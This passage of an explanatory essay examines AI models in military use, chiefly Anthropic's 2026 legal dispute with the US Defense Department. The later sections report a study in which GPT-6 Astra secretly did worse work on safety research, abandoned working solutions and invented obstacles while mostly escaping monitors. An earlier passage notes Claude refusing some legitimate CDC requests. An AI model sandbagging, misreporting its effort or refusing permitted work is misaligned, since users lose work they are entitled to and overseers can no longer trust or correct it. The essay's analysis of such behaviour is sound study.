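Neither rule clearly covers a system that advises on war. China's rule applies to services for the public, so a model used only within the army could fall outside it. The American order allows exceptions for national security systems. In both countries, the armed forces' own contracts and instructions probably matter more.

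### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about such a contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

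Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it switch to another supplier if it wanted a model without these limits.

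The department's main argument was that the president and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put it. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. Parloff (2026) reports that at a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government also argued that guardrails Anthropic had not disclosed could carry the company's private view of morality into military work.

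Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that limits what an elected government may lawfully do is using power that nobody voted to give it. But a supplier is entitled to say its product isn't fit for a particular use, and a government that disagrees can buy another. The two disputed uses are also the ones that would most help a ruler who wanted to stop depending on informers and soldiers.

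On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused, and the department formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed the company about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

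### Who could change Claude

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence before Lin contradicted this. Once Anthropic delivers a model for use on the department's systems, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what officials ask it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers would test before using. By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

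This arrangement prevents a developer from changing a ministry's model overnight, as it could with an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic still decides what values to train into each new version, while the ministry decides whether to adopt it and what instructions to give it. Training can also interfere with official work unintentionally. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this.

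The limits that caused the dispute were weaker than the argument about them suggested. They were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or to check whether the department complied. They would have restrained a government that honours its contracts, but not a ruler prepared to ignore the law. A model trained to refuse would be a stronger safeguard, though the department might find the refusals in testing and reject the model.

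### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers by banning every defence contractor from doing business with it. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

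The appeals court in Washington took a different view on 25 September, but it was judging a parallel designation under another law. It held by two votes to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* also quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, calling Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

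Katsas's worry is reasonable, but it applies to every company's models. It is a good reason to test them carefully and a weaker reason to exclude a single supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

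Whatever the court decides, the department can look for a more compliant supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from and that none of the others had raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the government broke with Anthropic. If five companies could supply a military model, and each independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing a use it thought was wrong, the chance that all five would refuse would be only 17 per cent. One company's refusal therefore does little to limit a determined government unless its competitors or the law impose the same limit.

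### Values that nobody chose

A model may also behave in ways that neither the state nor the developer wanted. The American leanings of Chinese models may be an example, since Beijing asked for something else. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a more troubling case, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

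OpenAI tested this by giving GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable, but only about 10 per cent when it was safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which often involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

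Military planning also involves tasks that could raise ethical doubts. If a model worked less hard on a plan to bomb a power station than on a plan to protect one, its users might conclude that the first plan was impractical. They would have trouble discovering that the model had made less effort. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed this behaviour, and a tester would have to grade nearly 500 items under each description to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10 and 16 per cent. Few ministries could run that many tests for each type of task they give a model.

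An AI adviser that secretly underperformed when asked to help with a war it considered unjust would be a poor safeguard, though some people might welcome one. Its doubts might be mistaken, and it might work just as badly on a plan for self-defence or on a system for checking that a rival was keeping to a treaty. GPT-6 Astra, for example, underperformed on work meant to make AI safer. A rival state also couldn't rely on resistance that nobody knew about, whereas it could inspect and test an agent built to refuse openly. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks on which Astra underperformed.
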